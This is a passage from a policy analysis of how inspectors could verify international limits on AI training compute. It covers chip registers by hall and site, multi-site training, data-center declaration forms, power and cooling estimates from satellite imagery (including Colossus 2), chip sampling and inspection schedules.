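Newer chips make the threshold very strict. By total processing performance, the US export-control measure, a Rubin chip equals about nine H100s, so the two chips on a single board would form a covered cluster. Running at 50% of its rated 4-bit training speed, one Rubin rack would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about nine days.

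How precise a unit's account has to be depends on such limits. A 1% error in the chip-hours of one of the Rubin halls equals the chip-hours of one full rack. That hardly matters if the rule concerns thousands of chips running for months, but under MIRI's limit it could hide a banned run every nine days. Inspectors would then need evidence about individual racks, even if the operator reported by hall.

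The definition of a covered cluster determines which chips fall under the agreement, but it doesn't divide them into accounts. All 33,840 chips on the example campus count together because they are in the same place. If a link to site B exceeds 25 gigabits per second, the chips there count as part of the same cluster. Combining the sites doesn't affect whether they meet the threshold, because both are far above it, but it would merge two places that inspectors have to count separately. The draft's register avoids some of this confusion by including the chips' location.

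A threshold also leaves smaller sets of chips uncovered, and these could be used together. Twelve separate sets of 16 H100s, each too small to be covered, could together reach 10²⁴ operations in about two months if coordinating them took no extra time. The draft bans such arrangements and would restrict research on training methods that make them possible. Enforcing the ban would depend on finding the sets, which Scher and colleagues expect to be quite difficult below 100 H100-equivalents.

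### How far apart can the chips be?

Training normally relies on chips that are close together. *Agora* (2026) puts the usual delay at less than ten microseconds and the usual link speed at hundreds of gigabits per second. *PowerScale* (2026) reports delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds between distant sites, with limited and variable bandwidth.

Despite this, companies have trained leading models across more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, and *FoMoE* (2026) adds Gemini 2.5. The distances between these data centers are not public, so the sites could be close together. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a group of Google data centers in Iowa and Nebraska in which three sites are about 15 miles (24 km) apart and another is about 50 miles (80 km) away.

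Microsoft has built a much longer connection between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Light in a fiber takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover that distance, hundreds of times longer than the delays within a normal cluster. Microsoft laid more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year to extend its AI network. Some of the dedicated cables are new and others are repurposed older ones, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

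Within a Fairwater site, each GPU has an 800-gigabit connection, and a single network can connect hundreds of thousands of them. Microsoft's announcement gives no bandwidth for the link between the sites and doesn't name a model trained on both. The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft has built for training at this distance, but weaker evidence that it has done so at full scale.

The bandwidth a training run needs depends on how it divides the work among sites. In one method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data and regularly combines its changes with those of the other sites. If the model has 500 billion parameters of two bytes each, every exchange moves one terabyte, which takes over five minutes at 25 gigabits per second. That is far too slow if the sites exchange changes every ten seconds. If they exchange them once an hour, stopping training for each exchange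 takes up only 9% of the time.

A family of methods called DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent in this way. It has been used to train a model with 10 billion parameters, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. That model is far smaller than the leading ones, and training over a distance is somewhat less efficient. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that a newer version, in which groups of chips no longer wait for each other, performs about as well as standard training at various scales. If that holds for the largest models, a limit on bandwidth will be a less reliable way to tell whether two sites are working together.

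In the other main method, each site holds part of the model and the sites constantly pass results to each other, which needs much more bandwidth. *PowerScale* cites Microsoft's linked sites as an example. Academic tests are much smaller. *GeoPipe* (2025), for example, used 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centers.

The largest plans have not been built. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10 GW training run across 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of fiber, and concludes that it is technically feasible. Such a run would use a hundred times as much power as the example campus.

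Over the ordinary internet, the one-terabyte exchange would take 37 hours, because home connections upload at only about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year but is unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. It could still exceed the limit in MIRI's draft, because that limit, 10²⁴ operations, is already below what the leading companies use.

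Large sites still dominate AI compute. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, published in October 2026, attributes recent progress almost entirely to a few companies with vast, centralized computing centers. Some of those centers are now used together, but each is still big enough to find and visit.

### Is place the wrong unit?

If one model can train in Wisconsin and Atlanta at once, an account for either site describes only part of the run. With the first training method, that part can look like the whole run. An inspector at the example campus would find a full copy of the model and 20.7 million chip-hours of training, but nothing in the halls to show that site B was doing the same amount. A company could therefore stay below a per-site limit on training by spreading the run across more sites.

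One reply is that the operator can declare linked sites as a single unit. The IAEA's template lets the agency combine, in its own accounts, material balance areas at several sites, and MIRI's definition adds together chips that share workloads. In the example, a joint account for the campus and site B would show all 41.5 million chip-hours.

This works for two sites that always train together, but large networks are more complicated. Microsoft has also linked its Fairwater sites to older supercomputers and the rest of its Azure cloud, and it assigns work among them as needed. According to TechInformed, the network serves OpenAI, Microsoft's superintelligence team and its Copilot products. If every link merged two accounts, most of Microsoft's AI chips could end up in one unit spread across a continent. Trucking racks from Atlanta to Wisconsin would then count as an internal move and wouldn't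 appear in the account.

It is better to combine the chip-hours and leave the chips where they are. The campus and site B would keep separate chip accounts, and the training run would have its own entry listing every hall it used:

10.4 million (Hall 1) + 10.4 million (Hall 2) + 20.7 million (site B) = 41.5 million chip-hours

If the operator leaves site B out of this entry, it still has to explain the 20.7 million chip-hours there. It would have to claim that the chips were idle, which power readings could contradict, or invent another job for them. But if site B itself is undeclared, its chip-hours appear in neither account and the sums still balance.

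The objection is therefore right about use but not about chips. Location also matters when sites are linked in a network. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* explains that efficient training across sites requires each site to work as a clean, well-structured unit. This suggests that separate accounts for each site can follow divisions the engineers already need.

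### Chip lists within halls within campuses

Nuclear accounts are nested. Each material balance area (MBA) contains many batches, and a batch is a portion of material that the operator treats as one unit at a measurement point. In a similar scheme for AI, each hall would have an account based on a list with one line per chip, and the hall totals would add up to the campus total. Jobs would go in a separate account that refers to the halls.

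When the eight racks move, the operator transfers 576 lines from Hall 1's list to Hall 2's. Both hall totals change and the campus total doesn't, so a missing tray shows up as a mismatch. During the refit, the lists identify the 12,240 chips that left, and the buyer's records should show the same serial numbers arriving. The training run adds one entry to the job account and doesn't change the lists.

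Nesting also helps catch an operator who borrows chips for a count, as with the uranium drum moved overnight between two storerooms. If Hall 2 is 576 chips short and the operator moves eight racks there from Hall 1 between the two counts, both totals look right, but the same 576 serial numbers appear in both counts. Someone could still forge serial numbers, so the scheme also depends on labels that are hard to copy.

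The accounting levels can differ between sites. At Fairwater, a single cluster fills a two-story building, and dividing it into halls might be artificial. The building could be one accounting area, with chips counted in each row. Microsoft gives a power limit of about 1,360 kW per row, enough for nine racks, or about 650 chips.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with this scheme. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would receive the detailed register every 90 days. An operator might prefer to report only hall totals and keep the chip lists on site, where inspectors could check them during visits. That would hide details of its hardware and repairs from anyone who broke into the inspectorate's computers. But if the missing 576 chips came from site B instead of Hall 1, inspectors could find the duplicates only by comparing lists from both sites. If those lists could not leave the sites, inspectors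 would have to count the campus and site B at the same time.

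## What would a data-center declaration contain?

A data-center declaration would correspond to the design information questionnaire (DIQ) that nuclear operators fill in. The operator would describe the site in enough detail for inspectors to work out how many chips it can run and which of them can work together. No government or inspectorate has issued such a form, so the twelve fields below are illustrative.

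| Field | What the operator declares | What it constrains | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator | Landlord, chip owner, operator, main customers | Who has to answer for the account | Property records, contracts, chip sellers' records |
| Purpose | Training, serving models to users, other computing | Which uses need explaining | Hardware or a network that doesn't suit the purpose |
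| Floor plans | Halls, doors, loading bays, cable entries | Space for racks; routes in and out | Building permits, images from before the roof went on |
| Grid connection | Megawatts the utility has agreed to supply | Power from the grid | The utility's records |
| Substations | Number and rating of transformers | Power that can enter at a usable voltage | Satellite images, the utility's records |
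| Backup and other generation | Number, rating and fuel of generators | Power beyond the grid's; load the site can carry in an outage | Air-quality permits, aerial images |
| Power distribution | Power limits for each hall and row | Load in each part of the building | Ratings on the equipment |
| Cooling | Type, number and rating of units | Heat the site can remove | Satellite and drone images, permits |
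| Rack positions | Location and power limit of each position | Number of racks | Power and coolant connections on the floor |
| Chip inventory | Model, number and serial numbers by hall | Number of chips and their computing power | A count, chip sellers' records |
| Internal network | Switches, cables and the racks they connect | Size of the largest cluster | Switch purchases, cables missing from the plan |
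| Outside links | Cables, their capacity and where they end | Data exchanged with other sites | Telecom companies' records |

A nuclear operator declares the plant's design and its inventory in separate documents. A data-center operator should probably do the same, because transformers and cooling towers last for years while the chip list changes with every repair. The operator could send a new chip list each quarter and update the design document before any planned change.

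### Owner, purpose and layout

In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. A contract can thus change the user of a whole site without any visible construction. The declaration form therefore needs a separate line for each role, such as owner and user, with dates.

Purpose is the easiest field to misstate. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier report from MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors would likely find it difficult to tell what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use if a well-resourced state tried to mislead them. The declared purpose would still help inspectors decide what to ask. For example, an operator that says a site only serves models to users should be able to explain why it has connected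 every hall for training at full speed.

Floor plans are easier to check, especially during construction, before the roof blocks satellites' view of the interior. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that images of the foundations could help analysts estimate how many rows of racks a building will hold.

The same report compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna, which planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that the foundations were still unfinished. The frame did not appear to be nearing completion until around August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". A declaration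 form would have to define such terms, or an operator could explain away almost any mismatch.

### From the power plant to the rack

Electricity passes through several stages before it reaches a chip. A substation lowers the voltage, and further equipment in the building distributes the power to the halls and racks. The stage with the least capacity limits the site. Suppose a data center has a 150 MW grid connection and 140 MW of transformers. Cooling and other overheads take 30 MW, which leaves 110 MW for the computers, but the equipment that feeds them can carry only 100 MW. The site's IT power is therefore 100 MW.

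Operators also install duplicate equipment in case something fails. Two 100 MW feeds, one of them a reserve, supply only 100 MW. The form should therefore show which equipment can run at the same time.

The grid connection can also understate a site's power. In May 2025, the Memphis utility said xAI's Colossus 1 data center was receiving 150 MW and xAI had requested another 150 MW. But xAI, now part of SpaceX, was also running its own gas turbines there. It had permits for 15 temporary turbines, and aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. The company later removed the extra turbines.

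The generators for Colossus 2 are off-site, at a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to the data center, according to the data company Cleanview. A form that covered only the grid connection and on-site generators would omit them.

Backup generators are weaker evidence. Air-quality permits often give their number and rating, and operators have often installed enough to carry a site's full load. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Low backup capacity therefore doesn't prove that a data center is small.

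### How many chips can 100 MW run?

If a rack draws 130 kW and holds 72 chips, 100 MW of IT power can run at most 769 racks, or about 55,000 chips, assuming the racks use all the power. Applying Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for other computing equipment leaves 87.7 MW for the AI servers and lowers the maximum to 674 racks, or about 48,500 chips.

Current racks draw more than 130 kW. SpaceX disclosed that its first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 Blackwell chips and 210 MW of "compute power", as quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers, which gives about 137 kW for every 72 chips. A Rubin rack draws 190 to 230 kW. The table also includes the older H100 for comparison, using a round figure of 10 kW per eight-chip server.

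| Hardware | Power per server or rack | Chips on 100 MW of IT power | Rated capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8 chips | 10 kW | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Blackwell, 72 chips | 137 kW | 46,000 | 115,000 |
| Rubin, 72 chips, power-saving setting | 190 kW | 33,000 | 290,000 |
| Rubin, 72 chips, faster setting | 230 kW | 27,000 | 240,000 |

The last column uses total processing performance, the measure in US export controls. Its figures are rated capacity, so chips in the power-saving setting would deliver less than the listed figures.

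At the same site power, newer hardware means fewer chips but more computing power. If inspectors know only that a site has 100 MW, the number of chips could vary by a factor of 2.6 and their rated capacity by a factor of about four. A treaty that limited megawatts would therefore allow more computing power with every new generation of chips.

Spare capacity widens the range further. If the operator has filled only half the rack positions, the 100 MW site might hold just 14,000 Rubin chips.

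The number of chips could also be higher, because a data center rarely draws its full capacity. An operator could install more chips than the site can run at full power and cap their combined load. If the chips drew 70% of their maximum on average, 100 MW would be enough for about 100,000 H100s. Under these assumptions, the possible number of chips ranges from 14,000 to 100,000, a factor of seven. Chips switched off in storage draw no power, so a power figure cannot limit their number.

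Power is more useful for checking a declared inventory than for estimating an unknown one. Suppose the operator of the 100 MW site declares 20,000 Rubin chips running in the faster setting. They fill 278 racks and, with the other computing equipment, need about 73 MW. The remaining 27 MW could run another 7,400 chips. The operator might be reserving it for an empty hall, which inspectors could visit.

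### The same check with heat

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. A site with 100 MW of IT power therefore has to remove 100 MW of heat from its computers, plus some from power supplies and lighting. If this other heat adds 10%, the cooling system needs 110 MW of capacity.

Now suppose the operator declares the same 20,000 Rubin chips but only 66 MW of cooling. After the allowance for other heat, this supports 60 MW of IT power, or about 16,000 chips at full power. The operator must have overstated the number of chips, understated the cooling or decided to run the chips below full power.

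A surplus of cooling is weaker evidence against a declaration than a shortage. A system that can remove 165 MW of heat could support about 41,000 Rubin chips, twice the declared number. But operators need extra capacity for hot days and broken units, and they may install cooling before the chips arrive.

An operator hiding a large number of running chips would have to hide both their power supply and their cooling. Checking the cooling is therefore worthwhile, even though on its own it gives no better estimate than checking the power supply.

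### Estimating power from satellite images

Epoch AI already makes a version of the heat check without any declaration. Its analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in satellite images, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor area of each unit. A statistical model turns these measurements into the cooling capacity of one unit. The model comes from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The rest is arithmetic:

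IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which by a standard conversion corresponds to about 212 MW.

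Epoch AI could check its estimates directly against the true cooling capacity at only two sites, and they were nearly perfect for both. Where it had another reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. This test favors the model, because Epoch AI used the reference data to tune it. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, though Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

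Its overall estimate of the error, within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, is a better guide. An estimate of 100 MW then means 71 to 140 MW, or about 20,000 to 38,000 Rubin chips in the faster setting. An operator could secretly add 20 MW of equipment, enough for about 5,500 of these chips, and stay well within that range.

The method also depends on recognizing the equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so its model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

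A declaration would remove some of these problems. If the operator stated the type and rating of every cooling unit, inspectors could check the equipment on site and use satellite images mainly to look for additions. They could also combine several kinds of evidence, as Epoch AI did for Stargate Abilene in Texas. Six sources, including direct reports, chip numbers and cooling, gave 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

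### Colossus 2 in 2026

Colossus 2 shows how such estimates can contradict a company's claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that the site was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. It was supposed to have 550,000 Blackwell chips, but satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). At 1.9 kW per chip, that much could cool at most 180,000 chips at full power. Epoch AI said the site couldn't cool all 550,000 even in winter.

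Epoch AI later reconstructed the site's growth from satellite and drone images and SpaceX's stock-market filing:

| Date | Chips in the filing | Server power in the filing | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | At least 440,000 | Over 830 MW | 946 MW |

The filing described the last step as the next phase of expansion, so Epoch AI needed evidence that SpaceX had carried it out. The cooling equipment it could see in June was enough for about 850 MW of IT power, and the turbines for about 900 MW. Epoch AI concluded that SpaceX had completed the expansion.

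The physical estimates agree well with the filing. The estimates of 850 and 900 MW are for all the computing equipment, so they should be compared with 946 MW rather than the filing's 830 MW, which covers only the servers. They fall about 10% and 5% below 946 MW, well within the method's error. The images therefore support the general size of the expansion but do not confirm the last 50,000 chips.

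A declaration would have to specify which measure of power it uses. In its amended filing, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX describes itself as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". In June, Colossus 2 had roughly 830 MW by server power and 946 MW by IT power. It exceeded a gigawatt only with Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads, which brought the total to 1.1 to 1.3 GW.

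### When a site mixes chips

Power is an even poorer guide to computing capacity if a site contains several types of chips. Google's data center in Omaha has four types of the company's TPU chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site's 237 MW of IT power supports the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects the site to have 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow by two thirds, while computing capacity would grow by a factor of 4.5.

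An operator could exploit such a mix. Suppose a 100 MW site splits its power equally between 35,000 H100s and 13,700 Rubin chips. The operator secretly removes 5,000 H100s, which frees about 7 MW, and uses it to run 1,960 more Rubin chips. The site's power and heat stay the same, and it has about 3,000 fewer chips. But the new chips have the computing capacity of about 17,000 H100s, so the site's total capacity rises by the equivalent of about 12,000 H100s.

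Inspectors can't detect the swap from a single power figure, because many combinations of the two chips add up to 100 MW. If the operator kept each type in its own hall and declared the power of each hall, the H100 hall would draw 7 MW less than declared and the Rubin hall 7 MW more. Where that isn't practical, inspectors would have to rely on the chip list.

Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers. They argue that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor and that chips are closer than buildings to what an agreement would regulate. At a declared site, the same approach would let inspectors compare the serial numbers of the chips installed there with those the chip makers had shipped.

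### Power connections and data connections

The declaration form should list a site's power connections separately from its data connections, because the grid connection helps determine how many chips can run but not which chips can work together.

Two sites could each have 381 Rubin racks and 100 MW of IT power but different internal networks. At the first site, a fast network connects all the racks, so about 27,000 chips can work on one model. At the second, each rack has only a slow link to the others, so the largest cluster is a single rack of 72 chips. Their declarations would have the same entries for power, cooling and chips, and would differ only in the internal network field.

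Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference as a control. In their example, each group of 128 chips would have fast internal connections and very slow ones to everything else. The slow links could carry a model's input and output text, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to the site. If an agreement used such limits, the declaration's network fields would matter as much as its chip list.

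A site's outside links can also change without affecting its power or chip list. The equipment at the ends of a fiber largely determines its speed, so an operator could upgrade a link without laying a new cable. The form should therefore cover unused fibers and the equipment at each end of a link, as well as the link's current speed.

### Could anyone require it?

The closest published proposal covers only part of this form. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programs could have a counterpart for AI models and for compute. She also assesses how complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start.

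Krawec discusses three of the 24 in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public information | A public database of AI news, research, company statements and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information beyond a state's obligations | Extra disclosures by AI companies, such as compute use and incidents | Medium |
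| Physical inventory listing, an itemized list of a facility's nuclear material | A hardware inventory report for each data center | Low |

The hardware inventory report would list a data center's chips, general-purpose processors, server boards, memory, storage, network hardware and cooling systems. The AI company or the data-center operator would send it confidentially to a central authority. The report would cover a declaration's chip inventory and parts of its cooling and network fields, but not its floor plans or power supply.

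Krawec rates the report low because it needs an authority that can compel companies to submit it, and none exists. She calls the idea "conceptually sound", so her objection is to its chances in the near future. That objection applies at least as strongly to the longer form. The public database scores high because independent researchers could build it without permission from companies or governments. Epoch AI's work on data centers already provides part of such a database.

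A government or a bloc of governments could get around Krawec's objection within its own borders. The European Union, for example, could add chip numbers, cooling and network links to the energy reports it already requires. But the expanded reports would give other governments little assurance unless those governments could read them and send inspectors to check them.

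## How could inspectors check a data center and find later changes?

Inspectors could check a data center during construction, during the operator's tests of the finished building, and after each refit, as the IAEA does at a nuclear plant. This method suits the building well. The chips and the network are harder to check because they can change completely between yearly visits, and most changes are innocent.

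### From the foundations to the first racks

Suppose the operator of the 100 MW campus adds a fifth hall, with 25 MW of IT power and positions for 100 Rubin racks. No inspectorate has a procedure for such a hall, so the checks below are illustrative.

| What inspectors compare with the design | Best time to look | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms and doors | Before builders close the walls and ceilings | Space for undeclared racks |
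| Cable routes | Before builders fill the trenches | A link to another hall or site |
| Power feeds | Before the operator switches on the power | A feed to an undeclared load |
| Generators | On delivery | Power beyond the declared supply |
| Cooling loops | Before builders cover the pipes | A branch to an undeclared room |
| Rack positions | Once the power and coolant connections are in place | Room for more chips than declared |
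| Chip serial numbers | When the racks arrive, then by sampling | Missing, swapped or undeclared chips |

Inspectors would need the construction schedule to time their visits, but they shouldn't rely on it alone, since the Federation of American Scientists found that official timelines and permits for two AI sites didn't match satellite images. Laser scans of each room, like those made in Finland's spent fuel tunnels, would give inspectors a record to compare the rooms against on later visits.

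Outside companies already do similar work for data-center owners. Intertek's *Independent lifecycle support for high-performance data centers* lists inspections during construction, checks of mechanical systems and visits to suppliers' factories among the company's services. Factory visits could also help inspectors check prefabricated power or cooling modules, which raise the same problem as factory-built reactors. But these companies work for the owner and check quality, so they have little reason to look for a hidden room.

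Inspectors could record their baseline during the commissioning tests, when contractors often use heaters called load banks to draw as much power as the computers will. Suppose the feeds entering the fifth hall can carry 28 MW, but the declared rack positions and other equipment account for only 25 MW. The remaining 3 MW could run 13 Rubin racks in a room missing from the plans, so inspectors would want to trace where it goes.

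Data Centre Solutions' *The AI data centre boom* warns that faster construction is putting these tests under pressure. It promotes a panel discussion by a commissioning company, which has an interest in saying so, but a shorter schedule would also leave inspectors less time.

### Sampling the chips

The fifth hall would hold 7,200 chips in 1,800 trays. Inspectors can count the racks by walking through the hall, but they might have to open every tray to read every serial number.

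A random sample takes much less work. Suppose the operator has replaced 72 chips, 1% of the total, with dummies. If inspectors check three random chips in each of the 100 racks, they have at least a 95% chance of finding a dummy. The chance is lowest if the operator puts one dummy in each of 72 racks, and it reaches 100% if all the dummies are in a single rack. Inspectors have to pick the chips after the operator has handed over its list, or the operator could prepare the trays they will check.

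Checking a sample of chips is only as reliable as the identifiers used to tell them apart. A chip could prove its identity with a secret digital key, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn of serious open questions about the security of such keys in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study. They suggest that adhesive glitter and photographs might be enough for a chip register that changes only after rare physical inspections. Glitter settles in a random pattern that is hard to copy, so inspectors could compare it with an earlier photograph.

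### Looking for a hidden room

Baker and colleagues suggest using design information verification (DIV) to make sure data centers have no hidden rooms for undeclared AI clusters. They class it as one of 15 supplementary mechanisms. They call a mechanism supplementary if it can't complete any of the main verification tasks, or if a state could clearly get around it even when inspectors apply it well.

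Design checks have two weaknesses. A building can match its plans exactly while its chips run a forbidden job, and an operator can avoid the check by putting a hidden cluster in another building.

They do cover a gap that satellites leave. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s. The hidden room with 13 Rubin racks would draw only 3 MW but have the rated capacity of about 8,000 H100s. It could also share the declared building's cooling equipment, which is the main feature analysts look for from above.

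Evading a supplementary check can also expose a state to other kinds of detection. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which satellites would miss. To build it, the state might need one of the few companies with experience in such work, whose employees could reveal the project. A hidden room would similarly require builders and electricians, who could also reveal it.

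This method can fairly be called "supplementary" because it can't verify an agreement by itself. The chip account still depends on it, because a count for each hall is reliable only if inspectors know every way in and out of that hall.

### Why later changes are hard to judge

The main equipment in a nuclear plant can stay in place for decades, but a data center can expand within months. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 2 data center doubled its number of chips twice between October 2025 and June 2026, the second time in about two months. An inspector who visited only in October would have missed both expansions.

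When an operator adds capacity in phases, empty space is normal. The fifth hall might open with 40 racks and 60 empty positions. If inspectors find 30 of those positions filled three months later, they can't tell whether anything is wrong unless the operator declared a schedule for filling them.

Repairs cause constant small changes, about 18 trays a month at the 1% rate assumed earlier. An undeclared pipe connection at Fordow was a clear breach, but technicians routinely carry trays out of data halls, so inspectors can tell a repair from a diversion only by following the tray's serial number.

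Some changes to the network leave no visible sign. Switch settings determine which machines can exchange data, so an administrator can divide the 7,200 chips into ten groups, or rejoin them, from a keyboard. Even random visits every five days on average would have a 99% chance of missing a change that lasted an hour.

Inspectors should therefore judge the network by its cables rather than its current settings. If the cables allow all 7,200 chips to work together, the operator should declare a cluster of 7,200. An agreement that caps cluster size would then need a physical limit, such as the slow links Scher and Thiergart suggest.

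A full refit is easier to follow because it involves heavy work. When the operator replaces Hall 4's Blackwell racks with Rubin racks, which draw more power each, it will probably need electricians to change the power feed to each position and plumbers to change the cooling. Inspectors could record the old chips before the work, watch the loading bay while the racks leave, and then repeat the baseline checks on the new equipment.

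Whole racks are also hard to take past a watched door. A recent Blackwell rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Single trays are much easier to move, so inspectors might also want cameras inside the hall. Baker and colleagues note that security cameras are already standard in data centers, but an inspectorate would need its own, built to show any tampering.

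### Which changes should the operator report?

The division below is an analysis, not an existing rule or a published proposal. Under it, a change requires advance notice if it would be hard to check afterwards or would let the site run more chips together.

| Change | Suggested notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New hall, door or cable entry | When the operator decides to build | Construction will hide parts of it |
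| More power or cooling | 60 days before | The site will be able to run more chips |
| Adding or replacing over 10% of a hall's chips within 90 days | 30 days before | Inspectors may want to watch the racks arrive or leave |
| New cables between halls or to another site | 30 days before | More chips will be able to work together |
| Smaller moves between halls | Within 7 days after | Both halls' records should show the same serial numbers |
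| Ordinary repairs | In the next quarterly chip list | Separate reports would be too frequent |
| New settings on declared cables | None | Inspectors already treat the connected chips as one cluster |

The 10% threshold applies to the total over 90 days, so that an operator can't present a refit as a series of repairs. In the fifth hall, the threshold is 180 trays, while ordinary repairs at 1% a month would involve 54 over the same period. An operator can't wait 60 days to replace a failed transformer, so the rules would need an exception for emergencies. The operator could report the work immediately and keep the broken equipment for inspectors to see.

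Advance notice also gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. Harack and colleagues envisage intensive inspections at the start, followed by visits when the operator wants to change its hardware, when the inspecting side requests a check, or when the site is randomly selected. The last two kinds of visit would help catch unreported changes.

The right thresholds depend on the agreement. Under MIRI's draft treaty, continuous on-site verification would leave few changes unobserved. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of US meat plants, which can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

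### Protecting secrets during a visit

Harack and colleagues think an inspector who walks through a data center is very unlikely to learn highly sensitive information. Using only their senses, inspectors would notice the layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what they came to check, but they couldn't see a model's weights or training data.

That argument is stronger for state secrets than for commercial ones. An AI company may want to hide an unreleased server or how it connects its racks. In arms control, to protect secrets, inspectors of nuclear weapons have weighed objects or measured them from outside instead of looking at them directly, and hosts have covered sensitive parts with shrouds. Harack and colleagues say negotiators would still have to devise equivalents for AI hardware.

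The two sides could agree on a route through the fifth hall that passes every door, power feed and cooling loop. Staff could cover screens and unreleased equipment beforehand. Technicians could bring the sampled trays to a table, where inspectors would read the labels without studying the rest of the rack.

Each of these protections could also help an operator cheat. A cover large enough for a rack can hide an undeclared rack, so inspectors should be able to measure the cover and trace the power and coolant connections beneath it. An operator who knows the agreed route also knows where inspectors won't go, so inspectors could choose a few extra doors at random during each visit.

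Negotiating such details can take a long time. According to Harack and colleagues, the verification protocol of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons is 500 pages long. They also advise states to keep AI hardware away from military equipment, so that inspectors checking chips don't see something more sensitive.

### How soon could inspections work?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (which one party can request at a particular site), and five include tamper-proof cameras. The number of proposals that include these measures is no evidence that they work.

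*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, who describe a much more demanding level of assurance for AI audits, with short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. They judged that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", so inspectors may not yet be able to rule out deception by a determined state.

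Harack and colleagues think a reasonable number of inspectors could check all of a data center's hardware once, recheck small parts of it later and make random visits. They think frequent full inspections of every chip are infeasible.

A rough calculation supports this. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If every tray held four chips and took ten minutes to check, opening them all once would take about 840,000 hours, or a year's work for 420 inspectors. Opening one tray in six, as in the sample above, would take 70 inspectors a year. These figures leave out travel and preparation.

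How soon inspectors could verify an agreement depends on what it regulates. Harack and colleagues say an operator can use established methods to show which hardware a building contains and how it is arranged. They think rules about what the chips compute can't be verified today, but could be within a few years if states made a serious effort. Designing, building and installing monitoring equipment outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock.

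These are the researchers' judgments, not results from a working system. Even if the new equipment arrives on time, inspectors would have to confirm that it is connected correctly and that no cable bypasses it.

### What 33 treaties suggest

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for lessons in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015.

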